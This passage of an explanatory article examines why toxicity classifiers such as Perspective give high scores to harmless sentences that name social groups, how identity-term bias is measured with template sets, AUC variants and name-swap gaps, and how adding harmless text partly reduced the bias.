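# Identity-term debiasing of toxicity classifiers: do the fixes teach the concept of abuse?

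## Why do toxicity classifiers mistake group names for abuse?

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores text, usually from 0 to 1, by how likely people are to find it abusive. News sites use these classifiers to sort reader comments, platforms use them to decide which posts to hide, and developers of language models have used them to remove abusive text from training data. Many early classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", because names of social groups had appeared so often in the abusive comments used for training that a name alone could raise the score. Researchers call words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "deaf" identity terms, and they call this fault identity-term bias.

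The definition of "toxicity" used here comes from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. This is broader than hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a protected group. For example, calling a fellow commenter an idiot can be toxic without being hate speech.

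### How a classifier learns from rated comments

Developers train a toxicity classifier by collecting comments, paying people to rate them, and letting an algorithm adjust the model's internal weights until its scores come close to the ratings. Nobody programs in a definition of toxicity, so the model learns to use any feature of the text that brings its scores closer to the ratings, whether or not that feature has anything to do with the definition.

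Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, did this for personal attacks, which are closely related to toxicity. They started with 63 million comments written between 2004 and 2015 on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and each other's work. They chose about 116,000 and had at least ten crowd workers judge whether each one contained a personal attack or harassment. The workers agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The classifier used only the text of a comment, not its author or the conversation around it. Its best version still reached an AUC of 0.966, meaning that a randomly chosen abusive comment had a 96.6% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The team estimated that the classifier was as good as the pooled judgement of three crowd workers.

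A classifier flags a text as toxic when its score passes a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of toxic texts that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate.

Missed abuse harms the people who receive it. In *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023) studied 57 million comments on editors' own talk pages in six languages. They measured how each editor's activity changed between the 100 days before a toxic comment and the 100 days after, and compared this with the change among similarly active editors who had received a harmless comment. On the English edition, a toxic comment was associated with a loss of about 1.2 active days. Newcomers who received one after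 their first or second edit had 1.8 times lower chances of continuing. The researchers acknowledge that some of this withdrawal may come from wider quarrels that also produced the toxic comments. But in a Wikimedia Foundation survey that Wulczyn and colleagues cite, 54% of editors who had experienced harassment said they took part less afterwards.

False positives harm the people whose writing is wrongly flagged. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, describe "mock impoliteness", the play insults that some LGBTQ people exchange to cope with hostility, and warn that software puts this speech at risk when it scores the insults without regard to their purpose. A classifier's mistake is easier to understand with a play insult than with "I am a gay man", which contains no insult. The people most likely to write that sentence belong to a group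 that moderation is supposed to protect.

### Perspective, the classifier that everyone used

The best-known toxicity classifier is Jigsaw's Perspective API, a free service that scores comments sent by other companies' software. Google's 2017 launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, described the score as a measure of how similar a comment was to ones that people had called toxic. The New York Times was an early partner. Its moderators were reading an average of 11,000 comments a day before publication, and the paper could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments. Jigsaw's retrospective, *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, reports that the API has more than 1,000 partners, supports 18 languages and is used almost two billion times a day, and that it tripled the number of Times articles open to comment.

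Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, advised against using the tool for automated moderation because its models made too many errors. It predicted, for example, that the models would wrongly flag comments that resembled earlier toxic conversations.

Users soon found that harmless sentences could score as toxic when they named a group. Roberts (2017), in *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, relayed a test by the technology site Engadget in which "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, while "I am a man" scored very low. Jigsaw's own slides, hosted by Data Council, show a naively trained model giving 0.82 to an announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival starts today and 0.46 to a one-line definition of a Muslim. The problem persisted after the first version of the service. A later audit, AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool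 from Google*, took a sentence agreeing with the previous comment and varied only its opening words. The sentence scored 32% when it began "As a Black woman" and 3% when it began "As a French man".

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It cites falling demand for a standalone tool as a reason and offers no help with moving to another one. Much research will lose its measuring tool. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service. Of these, 83 evaluated Perspective itself. Another 140 used it as a measuring tool, 50 to study online discourse, 29 to filter training text for language models and 61 to evaluate those models.

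They complain that a whole field adopted one company's definition of toxicity without checking it. The definition assumes that toxic comments drive people away, but they cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds made users spend less time there. The labels do not match the definition either. The published definition counts a comment as toxic only if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make people leave, but the rating instructions require only one of these two conditions. Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%.

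These are serious objections to Perspective as a scientific instrument, and they mean that what counts as abuse is less settled than the word "toxicity" suggests. But they do little to justify the score for "I am a gay man", which is harmless on any of the readings. Hartmann and colleagues also credit Jigsaw for publishing this failure, which few commercial providers would have done.

### How often "gay" appears in toxic comments

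Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw diagnosed the problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). They trained a neural network on 127,820 talk-page comments that raters had marked as toxic or non-toxic, then counted how often identity terms occurred in the toxic comments and in the whole collection. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and in 0.5% of all comments.

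Those two numbers are enough to work out how good a clue the word was, given one more: the share of comments that are toxic. In a test set from the same source it was 9.6%. By Bayes' rule,

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

So a comment in this collection that contained "gay" was toxic about 58% of the time, six times the rate for comments in general. Because the 3% is rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 67%. About 640 training comments contained the word, roughly 370 of them toxic and 270 harmless. The table gives the frequencies that Dixon and colleagues published for thirteen terms, with the same calculation in the last column.

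| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| islam | 0.10% | 0.08% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
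| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The bottom rows are shaky. A share of 0.03% comes to about 38 comments, and the toxic ones among them to one or two.

A classifier learns from how word use differs between toxic and harmless comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and, by subtraction, in about 0.23% of harmless ones, so it was roughly thirteen times as common in toxic text. In the sentence "I am a gay man", the words "I", "am" and "a" are too common everywhere to help much in detecting toxicity, so the score depends mostly on "gay". The sentence is also short, and Dixon and colleagues found that toxic comments tended to be short.

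Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a lesson for developers, makes a stronger claim, that most of the training comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were toxic and that the raters had labelled them correctly. In the published table, however, "gay" is the only one of thirteen terms for which more than half the comments are toxic. Google may have been describing other data, since Perspective's models were trained on more comments than Jigsaw released. Even when most comments containing a word are not toxic, the word raises a classifier's score if it doubles the chance that a comment is toxic, as "Muslim" does in this table.

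### Two rules that fit the same labels

The 58% figure is true of the data, and a classifier that ignored it would predict those labels slightly worse. But it is not part of what makes a comment toxic. The intended concept is the rule that the designers wanted the classifier to learn. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means.

*UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, defines a spurious correlation as any case where the probability of a label given some attribute differs from the label's overall probability (P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)). "Gay" qualifies because the probability of a toxic label is 58% for text containing the word and 9.6% overall. "Idiot" would also qualify, although a toxicity classifier ought to react to it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) comes closer to separating the two words by defining a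 spurious feature as one that predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. Group names fit this definition because a rant normally remains a rant when the name is removed. Adding the name to a friendly sentence also normally leaves it friendly.

*UNMASK* also distinguishes a pattern in the data from a model's reliance on it, since a trained model may exploit only some of the available patterns. Word counts alone therefore can't show that a classifier relies on group names. The evidence for that comes from its scores, such as the 87% for "I am a gay black woman".

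Training can settle on the shortcut because it causes few errors on the training set. Suppose one rule labels a comment toxic if it attacks people, and a second labels it toxic if it names a group that people often attack. Both rules correctly label a comment that calls gay people disgusting and a polite question about a footnote. The second rule misses insults that name no group, but a classifier can also learn the vocabulary of those insults. It would then go wrong only on harmless comments that mention a group. For "gay" there were about 270 of these, or 0.2% of the training set. The second rule would also help the classifier catch some attacks on gay people that contain no swear word, because the group's name is then the easiest clue to find.

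The first rule is harder to learn because it requires telling "gay people are just like everyone else" from "gay people are gross", which depends on how the words combine. Dixon and colleagues say that their networks could capture such dependencies, but that with too little data there was "no error signal" to require it. Judging by the counts, the signal was probably weak for "gay" and nearly absent for "transgender", which appears in about 26 comments in the whole training set.

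Ordinary testing does not expose the problem, since a test set from the same source has the same skew. Their unrepaired classifier had an AUC of 0.960 on such a set. The problem is also common outside toxicity classification. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) surveys work on models that rely on image backgrounds, rare words or demographic attributes, and that have high average accuracy but unacceptable results for particular subgroups.

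### Where the imbalance comes from

Part of the reason is that some groups are attacked more than others, and attacks on a group often name it. In its annual survey, ADL (2024), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, found the highest rates of online hate and harassment among transgender (63%), LGBTQ+ (49%) and Muslim (47%) adults. "Gay" is also used as a general insult against people who are not gay, which may help explain why it is so far above "transgender" in the table.

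The way researchers collect comments matters at least as much. When Wulczyn and colleagues drew talk-page comments at random, only 0.9% were personal attacks, too few to train on. They added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacking others. Attacks made up 16.9% of the added comments and 11.7% of the combined collection. Dixon and colleagues took their comments from the same project. If "gay" were thirteen times as common in toxic as in harmless comments across all talk pages, and 0.9% of comments were toxic, a comment containing the word would be toxic about 10% of the time instead of 58%. The estimate is rough, because blocked users may insult people differently from others and a personal attack is not quite the same as a toxic comment. Still, it suggests that toxic comments made up most of those containing the word only because the researchers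 had looked for abuse.

Other collection methods can skew the data further. Wulczyn and colleagues describe one earlier team that grew a huge set of training tweets from a small seed set, and another that proposed using all the comments in certain online communities as examples of hate speech. With the second method, any name that a hateful forum uses often becomes evidence of hate, even when it appears in harmless comments. Keyword searches carry a similar risk. If the abusive examples come from a search for slurs and the harmless ones from everyday conversation, most mentions of the targeted groups will be in the abusive examples.

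The choice of raters can also affect which comments are labeled toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that, other things being equal, the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for participants who identified as LGBTQ+. If other raters were evenly split on a comment, an LGBTQ+ rater would have a 62% chance of rating it toxic. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists a study that found raters' identity affects how they label comments about identity. Raters' reactions to dialect add another bias. For group names, though, raters seem to be the smallest cause. Google reports that the labels on the identity comments were right, and perfectly accurate labels on an unbalanced set of comments would still have taught the classifier to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity.

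### A biased model and an unfair use

Dixon and colleagues distinguish bias in a model from unfairness in how people use it. Every toxicity classifier is biased in one sense, because its designers want it to score toxic comments higher than harmless ones. The bias is unintended when the model performs better for comments about some groups than for comments about others. Identity-term bias is a narrower case, measurable from the text alone, in which the model performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. They use "unfairness" to mean harm to people, which depends on how the model is used.

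They imagine a model that scores every comment containing the word "gay" above the threshold, and consider its use on three websites. The first deletes every comment above the threshold, which makes it hard to discuss topics where the word comes up naturally and is unfair to people who want to write about them. On the second, moderators check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores. Comments with "gay" are reviewed first and may appear sooner, which puts people who didn't use the word at a disadvantage. The third also sorts comments for review but publishes them all at once, so the same bias may not harm the people who write there at all.

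A publisher can therefore limit the damage without changing the model, as Conversation AI's advice against automatic moderation implied. But a company that offers one model to a thousand partners does not control how each of them uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues chose to repair the model. They listed 51 identity terms and added harmless text containing the worst-affected terms to the training data. Later researchers swapped one group name for another in the training comments, or penalised the model when its score depended on the name.

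Fixes of this kind usually start from a list of words. They might teach a classifier to respond to what a comment does to the people it mentions, or they might leave it mostly unchanged, except that a few dozen words no longer affect its score. A test limited to the listed words could easily produce the same results in both cases. Which of these outcomes do the fixes produce?

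## How is identity-term bias measured?

To measure how often a classifier makes mistakes like the 87% score for "I am a gay black woman", and whether a later version makes them less often, researchers need many test texts with known labels and group mentions, and a formula that turns the scores into a number. Group measures compare the classifier's performance on texts about one group with its performance on other texts. Swap measures record how far the score moves when the group's name in a text is changed.

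### Template sets

Comments that mention gay people differ from comments that mention Canadians in length, subject and tone, as well as in the identity term. Dixon and colleagues removed these other differences by inserting each identity term into the same templates. The harmless templates include "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "[identity] people are just like everyone else", and the toxic ones include "I hate all [identity]" and "[identity] people are gross and universally terrible". The set has 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, with about 1,500 for each of some 50 terms. Because every term appears in the same phrases, a classifier that does worse on "gay" than on "Canadian" must be reacting to the word.

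The sentences are much less varied than a reader might expect from a set of 77,000. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022), Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh examined a later version that Jigsaw used to test Perspective. That version had only five templates with identity terms, and one of them supplied about 72,000 of the 75,700 sentences. That template consists of a name, "is a", an adjective and an identity term, so the adjective alone determines whether the sentence is toxic. A program that only checked for words on a list of nasty adjectives could classify nearly all of these sentences correctly.

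The results also depend on how the templates are worded. Seshadri and colleagues trained one classifier and tested it on the original templates and on 43 rewordings with much the same meaning, such as "can be described as a" in place of "is a". With the rewordings, a standard measure of bias in false positives fell by 25%, and its counterpart for false negatives rose by 127%. A modest improvement on one template set is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has become less biased.

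### Error rate equality difference

The measure that moved by 25% adds up how far each term's false positive rate lies from the overall rate:

False positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

Here FPR is the false positive rate on the whole template set, and FPRₜ is the rate on sentences containing the term t. The false negative version has the same form. Suppose a test has three terms with equal numbers of harmless sentences, and a classifier flags 60% of those with "gay", 20% of those with "Muslim" and 10% of those with "Canadian". The overall rate is 30%, and the absolute differences from it add up to 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.60.

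The sum is zero whenever every term has the same error rate, however high that rate is. A classifier that flagged every sentence would have a false-positive sum of zero. The sum also grows with the number of terms, which makes published figures hard to interpret. Dixon and colleagues give 74.13 for their unrepaired classifier, but with 50 equally common terms the sum cannot exceed 25. They trained each model ten times, so the figure probably adds up all ten runs. That would make it about 7.4 per model, or an average distance of 0.15 per term. Seshadri and colleagues got a similar figure, 7.69, for their single classifier on the original templates.

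A more basic weakness is that error rates depend on the chosen threshold. Dixon and colleagues used the one at which the false positive and false negative rates were equal on ordinary comments. Suppose a classifier gives 0.6 to every harmless sentence with "gay" and 0.2 to every other harmless sentence. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags all of the first group and none of the second. At 0.7, it flags neither group, so the measured bias in false positives disappears even though the scores are the same. Perspective's users set their own thresholds or use none, so no single threshold represents them all.

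### Pinned AUC

AUC needs no threshold, because it depends only on whether toxic comments score higher than harmless ones. But calculating it separately for each term misses bias that raises the scores of toxic and harmless comments alike. Dixon and colleagues illustrated this with simulated scores for comments containing "tall", "average" or "short". Comments with "short" scored much higher than the others, whether or not they were toxic. Toxic comments still mostly outscored harmless ones within each term, so the AUC was 0.93 for all three. When they pooled the comments, the AUC dropped to 0.79, but the pooled figure does not show which term caused the drop.

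They therefore proposed pinned AUC, which mixes the comments containing a term with an equally large sample of all comments:

pAUCₜ = AUC(s(Dₜ) + s(D)), with |s(Dₜ)| = |s(D)|

D is the full set of comments, Dₜ is the set of comments containing the term, and s is a random sample. In the simulation, the metric was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words, which correctly picks out "short".

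Much the same team warned against pinned AUC in 2019. A mixture of the group's comments and a general sample contains four kinds of pairs of a harmless and a toxic comment: both come from the group, both come from the general sample, only the harmless one comes from the group, or only the toxic one does. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) showed that pinned AUC is an average of the AUCs for these four kinds, weighted by how many pairs of each the mixture contains. Its value therefore depends on how many of the group's comments are harmless.

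Suppose a classifier ranks every pair correctly except those that match a harmless comment about the group with a toxic comment from the general sample, and it ranks only half of those correctly. If both samples are half toxic, these pairs make up a quarter of the total and pinned AUC is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. Deleting half of the group's harmless comments and drawing equal samples again reduces these pairs to about 17% of the total and raises the same classifier's pinned AUC to 0.914.

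Borkan and colleagues deleted half of the harmless sentences with "gay" from the template set used to test the first version of Perspective's toxicity model. The pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, even though the model hadn't changed. The original template set avoids this problem because half of the sentences for every term are toxic, but real comments are never so evenly balanced. Worse, the distortion makes the classifier look better for groups with few harmless comments, which are the groups most likely to suffer from the bias.

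### Three AUCs in place of one

The remedy was to stop averaging. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) divided the test comments into those about a group (D_g) and the rest, which they called the background (D). They then split each part into toxic comments (+) and harmless ones (−), and defined three measures:

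- Subgroup AUC = AUC(D_g⁻ + D_g⁺), which compares the group's harmless comments with its toxic ones.
- BPSN AUC = AUC(D⁺ + D_g⁻), which compares the group's harmless comments with toxic background comments. The letters stand for "background positive, subgroup negative", and "positive" means toxic.
- BNSP AUC = AUC(D⁻ + D_g⁺), which compares the group's toxic comments with harmless background comments.

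A low BPSN AUC warns of false positives for the group, and a low BNSP AUC warns of false negatives. Suppose a classifier gives these scores to eight comments:

| Comment | About gay people? | Toxic? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our gay neighbours moved in today | yes | no | 0.70 |
| My brother is gay | yes | no | 0.80 |
| Gay people are gross | yes | yes | 0.90 |
| I hate all gay people | yes | yes | 0.95 |
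| The council meets on Monday | no | no | 0.10 |
| I enjoyed this article | no | no | 0.20 |
| What a stupid thing to write | no | yes | 0.60 |
| You are an idiot | no | yes | 0.75 |

Both toxic comments about gay people score higher than both harmless ones, so subgroup AUC is a perfect 1.0. BNSP AUC is also 1.0, since 0.90 and 0.95 are above 0.10 and 0.20. The classifier ranks only one of the four BPSN pairs correctly, scoring the comment about the neighbours (0.70) below "You are an idiot" (0.75), so BPSN AUC is 0.25. No threshold classifies every comment correctly, because one low enough to catch both insults also flags both harmless comments about gay people, and one high enough to spare those comments misses both insults.

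The first version of Perspective's model had the same fault on the template set. For "homosexual", its subgroup AUC was 0.98 but its BPSN AUC was 0.43, so more than half the time it gave a harmless sentence with that word a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it. For "gay", the figures were 0.98 and 0.57.

A classifier can also give a group somewhat higher scores without putting any comments in the wrong order. To detect this, Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap, which compares toxic comments with toxic comments, or harmless with harmless. For toxic comments it is

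Positive AEG = ½ − P(a background toxic comment scores higher than a toxic comment about the group).

The negative AEG makes the same comparison for harmless comments. Both gaps range from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that comments with the term and background comments are equally likely to score higher. In the table above, no background comment scores higher than a comment about gay people with the same label, so both gaps are 0.5, the maximum. For "bisexual", Perspective's first model had a BPSN AUC of 0.97 and a negative AEG of 0.35. Harmless sentences with the word tended to score higher than other harmless sentences, but seldom as high as toxic ones.

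All of these measures depend on the order of the scores and ignore the distances between them. If all comments started with the same score and a classifier added 0.001 to those about a group, the AEG would reach 0.5, although nobody would notice the difference in practice. The measures also all failed to detect a difference in one of the team's simulations, where a group's scores had the same centre as the background's but were more widely spread.

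### The Civil Comments data

These measures work even when the numbers of harmless and toxic comments are uneven, so researchers can use them on real discussions. In a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, Jigsaw's engineers wrote that template sentences lack the complexity and variety of real forum comments. They therefore used the archive of Civil Comments, a commenting plugin that closed in 2017. The comments date from 2015 to 2017 and come from about 50 English-language news sites, according to the dataset's documentation by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software project.

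Jigsaw had people rate 1.8 million of the comments for toxicity. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that ten people usually rated each comment, though some comments had more than a hundred raters. A comment's toxicity value is the share of raters who found it toxic, so 0.7 means seven out of ten. For about 450,000 comments, raters also answered multiple-choice questions, such as which genders or which races or ethnicities the comment referred to.

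Overall, 8% of the comments were toxic. The rate was 28% among comments that mentioned homosexuality, and it was also above average for every other group for which Borkan and colleagues published a figure: 14% for women, 15% for men, 21% for transgender people and 23% for heterosexual people. The rate for heterosexual people is probably high because comments name heterosexuality mostly in arguments about homosexuality. The imbalance that produced the bias on Wikipedia was thus present on news sites too, even though the collectors had not sought out blocked users.

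Unlike a word list, human annotators can use context to judge which identities a comment refers to. A comment about "same-sex marriage" concerns gay people even if it contains none of the terms on Dixon and colleagues' list, and "people who do not believe in any god" describes atheists without the word. A search for listed terms would put both comments in the background. It would also count a comment about white paint as one about race. If a fix and its test were built from the same list, both would miss "same-sex marriage", so the test would not reveal that gap in the fix.

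The templates also overstated how well Perspective's first model handled real comments. The model had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for "gay" on template sentences, where it had to separate phrases like "are gross" from "are just like everyone else". That score suggests that it could easily tell abuse of gay people from harmless talk about them. But on real comments under 100 characters that mentioned homosexuality, its scores for toxic and harmless comments overlapped almost entirely.

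Real data have their own weaknesses. All of the group measures treat the raters' labels as correct, which Borkan and colleagues call a significant assumption. If raters and classifier share a prejudice against a harmless comment, the classifier's high score counts as a success. The raters also did not see the comment the writer was replying to, so they may have misjudged some jokes and quotations. The comments with identity labels are not a random sample, because Jigsaw used earlier models to select some that were likely to mention a group. Phrases that those models did not recognise as mentioning a group are probably rarer in the sample than in the archive.

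Others have since summarised the same labels differently. Jigsaw's public competition used a combined score built from AUCs. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for models that face unfamiliar data, instead takes the lowest true positive or true negative rate (the share of toxic or harmless comments classified correctly) across eight groups. Using the worst case prevents good results for most groups from hiding a bad result for one, but unlike AUC, it requires a threshold.

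### Changing the name and watching the score

Swap measures need no toxicity labels, since they compare a text with an altered copy of itself. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, defined the counterfactual token fairness gap, or swap gap, of a text x as

swap gap(x) = average over x′ in Φ(x) of |f(x) − f(x′)|,

where f is the classifier's score and Φ(x) is the set of texts made by replacing the identity term in x with others. The gap for a dataset is the average over all texts that contain a listed term.

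The unrepaired classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98. Replacing "gay" lowered the score to 0.46 for "Muslim", 0.28 for "Jewish", 0.04 for "Christian" and 0.02 for "straight". The sentence's gap over these four swaps, which is the average difference from 0.98, is 0.78. The classifier's average gap across real harmless comments from an internet forum was 0.14.

A classifier can have a swap gap of zero without detecting abuse. It could give every text a score of 0.5, or rate "gay people are gross" and "straight people are gross" as equally harmless. Some swaps also produce nonsense, and others change the correct label, as when "That's so gay" becomes "That's so straight". Garg and colleagues reduced these problems by measuring the gap only on texts of at most ten words or word pieces, and by reporting harmless and toxic texts separately. Their main results therefore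 apply to short, harmless comments.

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, applied the idea to the names of famous people. One toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90, and the same sentence at 0.80 with Katy Perry's name, 0.74 with Taylor Swift's and 0.69 with Rihanna's. The researchers took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, replaced a "he" or "she" in each comment with the names of controversial people, and calculated four quantities. In the formulas, xₙ is the comment x with the name n in place of the pronoun.

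- ScoreSens(n) = average over x of [f(xₙ) − f(x)], the effect of one name.
- ScoreDev = average over x of the standard deviation of f(xₙ) across names.
- ScoreRange = average over x of [highest f(xₙ) − lowest f(xₙ)].
- LabelDist = average over n of [1 − |A ∩ Bₙ| / |A ∪ Bₙ|], where A is the set of comments flagged with the pronoun and Bₙ the set flagged with the name.

For the four sentences about singers, the range is 0.21 and the standard deviation is about 0.08. On real comments, the effects were smaller, with a ScoreRange of 0.10 to 0.12 and a ScoreDev of just over 0.02. Some names raised toxicity scores by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered them by almost 0.02.

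Small shifts like these can still change many decisions. If a classifier flags ten comments with the pronoun and ten with a name, and eight comments are in both groups, LabelDist is 1 − 8/12 = 0.33. Prabhakaran and colleagues found values between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. Names also tended to move the score more when the comment had a low score to begin with (a correlation of −0.48). A name therefore has the most influence when the rest of the comment contains little sign of abuse, as in "I am a gay man".

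The method assumes that a name should not affect a comment's score. Its inventors point out that this is sometimes false, since "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should not get the same score. They argue that trends across a set of comments are still informative if the comments are varied enough.

### Why group and swap measures disagree

A classifier can pass a group measure and fail a swap measure, or the reverse. Garg and colleagues explain this with two identity terms that never appear in the same contexts. Suppose that in the test data "gay" appears only in comments about weddings and "Muslim" only in comments about mosques. A classifier that gets all of these comments right has equal error rates for both groups, yet it might flag any comment that puts "gay" next to "mosque". The group measure misses this fault because the test data contains no such comment, but replacing "Muslim"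 with "gay" in a comment about mosques creates one.

In the reverse case, a classifier ignores group names but has learned to treat the word "marriage" as a sign of toxicity. Swapping "gay" for "Muslim" never changes its score, so its swap gap is zero. It still flags more harmless comments about gay people than about Muslims if the comments about gay people mention marriage more often.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, produced this second case on purpose. They trained a simple model that predicts people's occupations from online biographies by adding up a weight for each word, then set the weights of all explicitly gendered words to zero. Swapping "he" and "she" could no longer affect a prediction, so the swap measure was zero for every occupation. The group measure was still nonzero for most occupations, because other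 words in the biographies differed between men and women.

The two kinds of measure can give opposite results. When Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on Civil Comments, it caught toxic comments about women 2.8 percentage points less often than toxic comments about men. But when they produced male and female versions of the same toxic comments, it caught the female versions 2.3 points more often. Both results can be true if female words raise the score a little while the toxic comments people write about women are subtler and so harder to catch. The group measure is therefore the right one for finding which group gets worse protection, and the swap measure for testing whether the classifier reacts to gendered words.

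Two measures of the same kind can also give different results. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, 2021) covers 146 papers and expresses their measures as versions of three general formulas. It traces the differences in measured bias to the settings chosen for those formulas.

These disagreements make it risky to judge a fix by the measure it was designed to improve. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, balancing the training comments between men and women about doubled the swap gap on toxic comments. Yet they found that earlier researchers who trained with swapped copies had often reported swap measures alone. The only exception they found was Garg and colleagues' paper.

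## Does adding harmless text about a group remove the bias?

Adding harmless text reduces the bias, mainly for the words and comment lengths it covers, but some bias remains even for those. Dixon and colleagues used this method, called data balancing, after their word counts showed that the training data had too few harmless comments containing "gay".

The scarcity was about as bad as the published frequencies suggested. In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) found that 868 of the 159,686 comments in the full collection contained "gay", and that 57.4% of those were toxic.

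### Filling in the missing comments

Dixon and colleagues identified the terms on their list that were most over-represented in toxic comments and grouped the comments by length. Within each group, they added harmless texts containing each of these terms until the share of comments with that term that were toxic matched the share for comments in general.

The length bands matter because toxic comments tend to be short. If all the added texts were long, a network could learn that "gay" is harmless in a long passage and still treat it as a sign of toxicity in a short sentence such as "I am a gay man".

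The training set had about 370 toxic comments with "gay" and 270 harmless ones. Lowering the toxic share to 9.6% would take roughly 3,200 more harmless texts, for a total of about 3,850. The team added 4,620 texts for all terms together. The number added for "gay" was probably lower than 3,200, because short comments are toxic more often, so the short length bands needed fewer additions.

The team took passages from Wikipedia's articles, since harmless comments on talk pages were so rare that finding enough of them would have been expensive or impossible. That rarity had caused the bias. The team assumed that the article passages were harmless, and raters who checked 1,000 of them agreed in 99.5% of cases.

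### What 4,620 passages changed

Dixon and colleagues compared three versions of the same neural network. They trained the baseline on the original 127,820 comments and the balanced version on those comments plus the 4,620 selected passages. A control version got 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles instead, to check whether any extra text would help. They trained each version ten times because results vary between runs.

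| Measure | Baseline | Balanced | Random passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| False positive equality difference | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
| False negative equality difference | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |
| Pinned AUC equality difference | 6.37 | 4.07 | 6.84 |

Balancing reduced the false positive difference by 29%. Zhang and colleagues reprint the baseline and balanced figures as 7.413 and 5.294, which suggests that the original figures are totals over ten runs. If so, the average term's distance from the overall false positive rate fell from 15 percentage points to 11, which is an improvement but still far from equal treatment.

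The random passages made every measure slightly worse, so the gain came from the selected passages' content. The harmless additions could have made the balanced network miss more of the abuse that contained the listed words, but its misses became more even, with the false negative difference falling by 16%.

The added harmless passages were encyclopedia prose, while the toxic examples were comments, so the network could have learned little more than that "gay" is harmless in an encyclopedia. The results suggest that the effect wasn't limited to encyclopedia prose, since "I am a gay person, ask me anything" does not sound like Wikipedia. But the difference in style may be one reason so much of the bias remained.

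### Perspective before and after

Jigsaw used the same technique on its commercial product, Perspective. Borkan and colleagues compared the first version of its toxicity model, TOXICITY@1, with TOXICITY@6, which Jigsaw had built with added harmless text. The table shows two of their measures on template sentences. BPSN AUC is low when harmless sentences with an identity term score higher than toxic sentences without it. Negative AEG is high when harmless sentences with the term score higher than other harmless sentences.

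| Term | BPSN AUC, @1 | BPSN AUC, @6 | Negative AEG, @1 | Negative AEG, @6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
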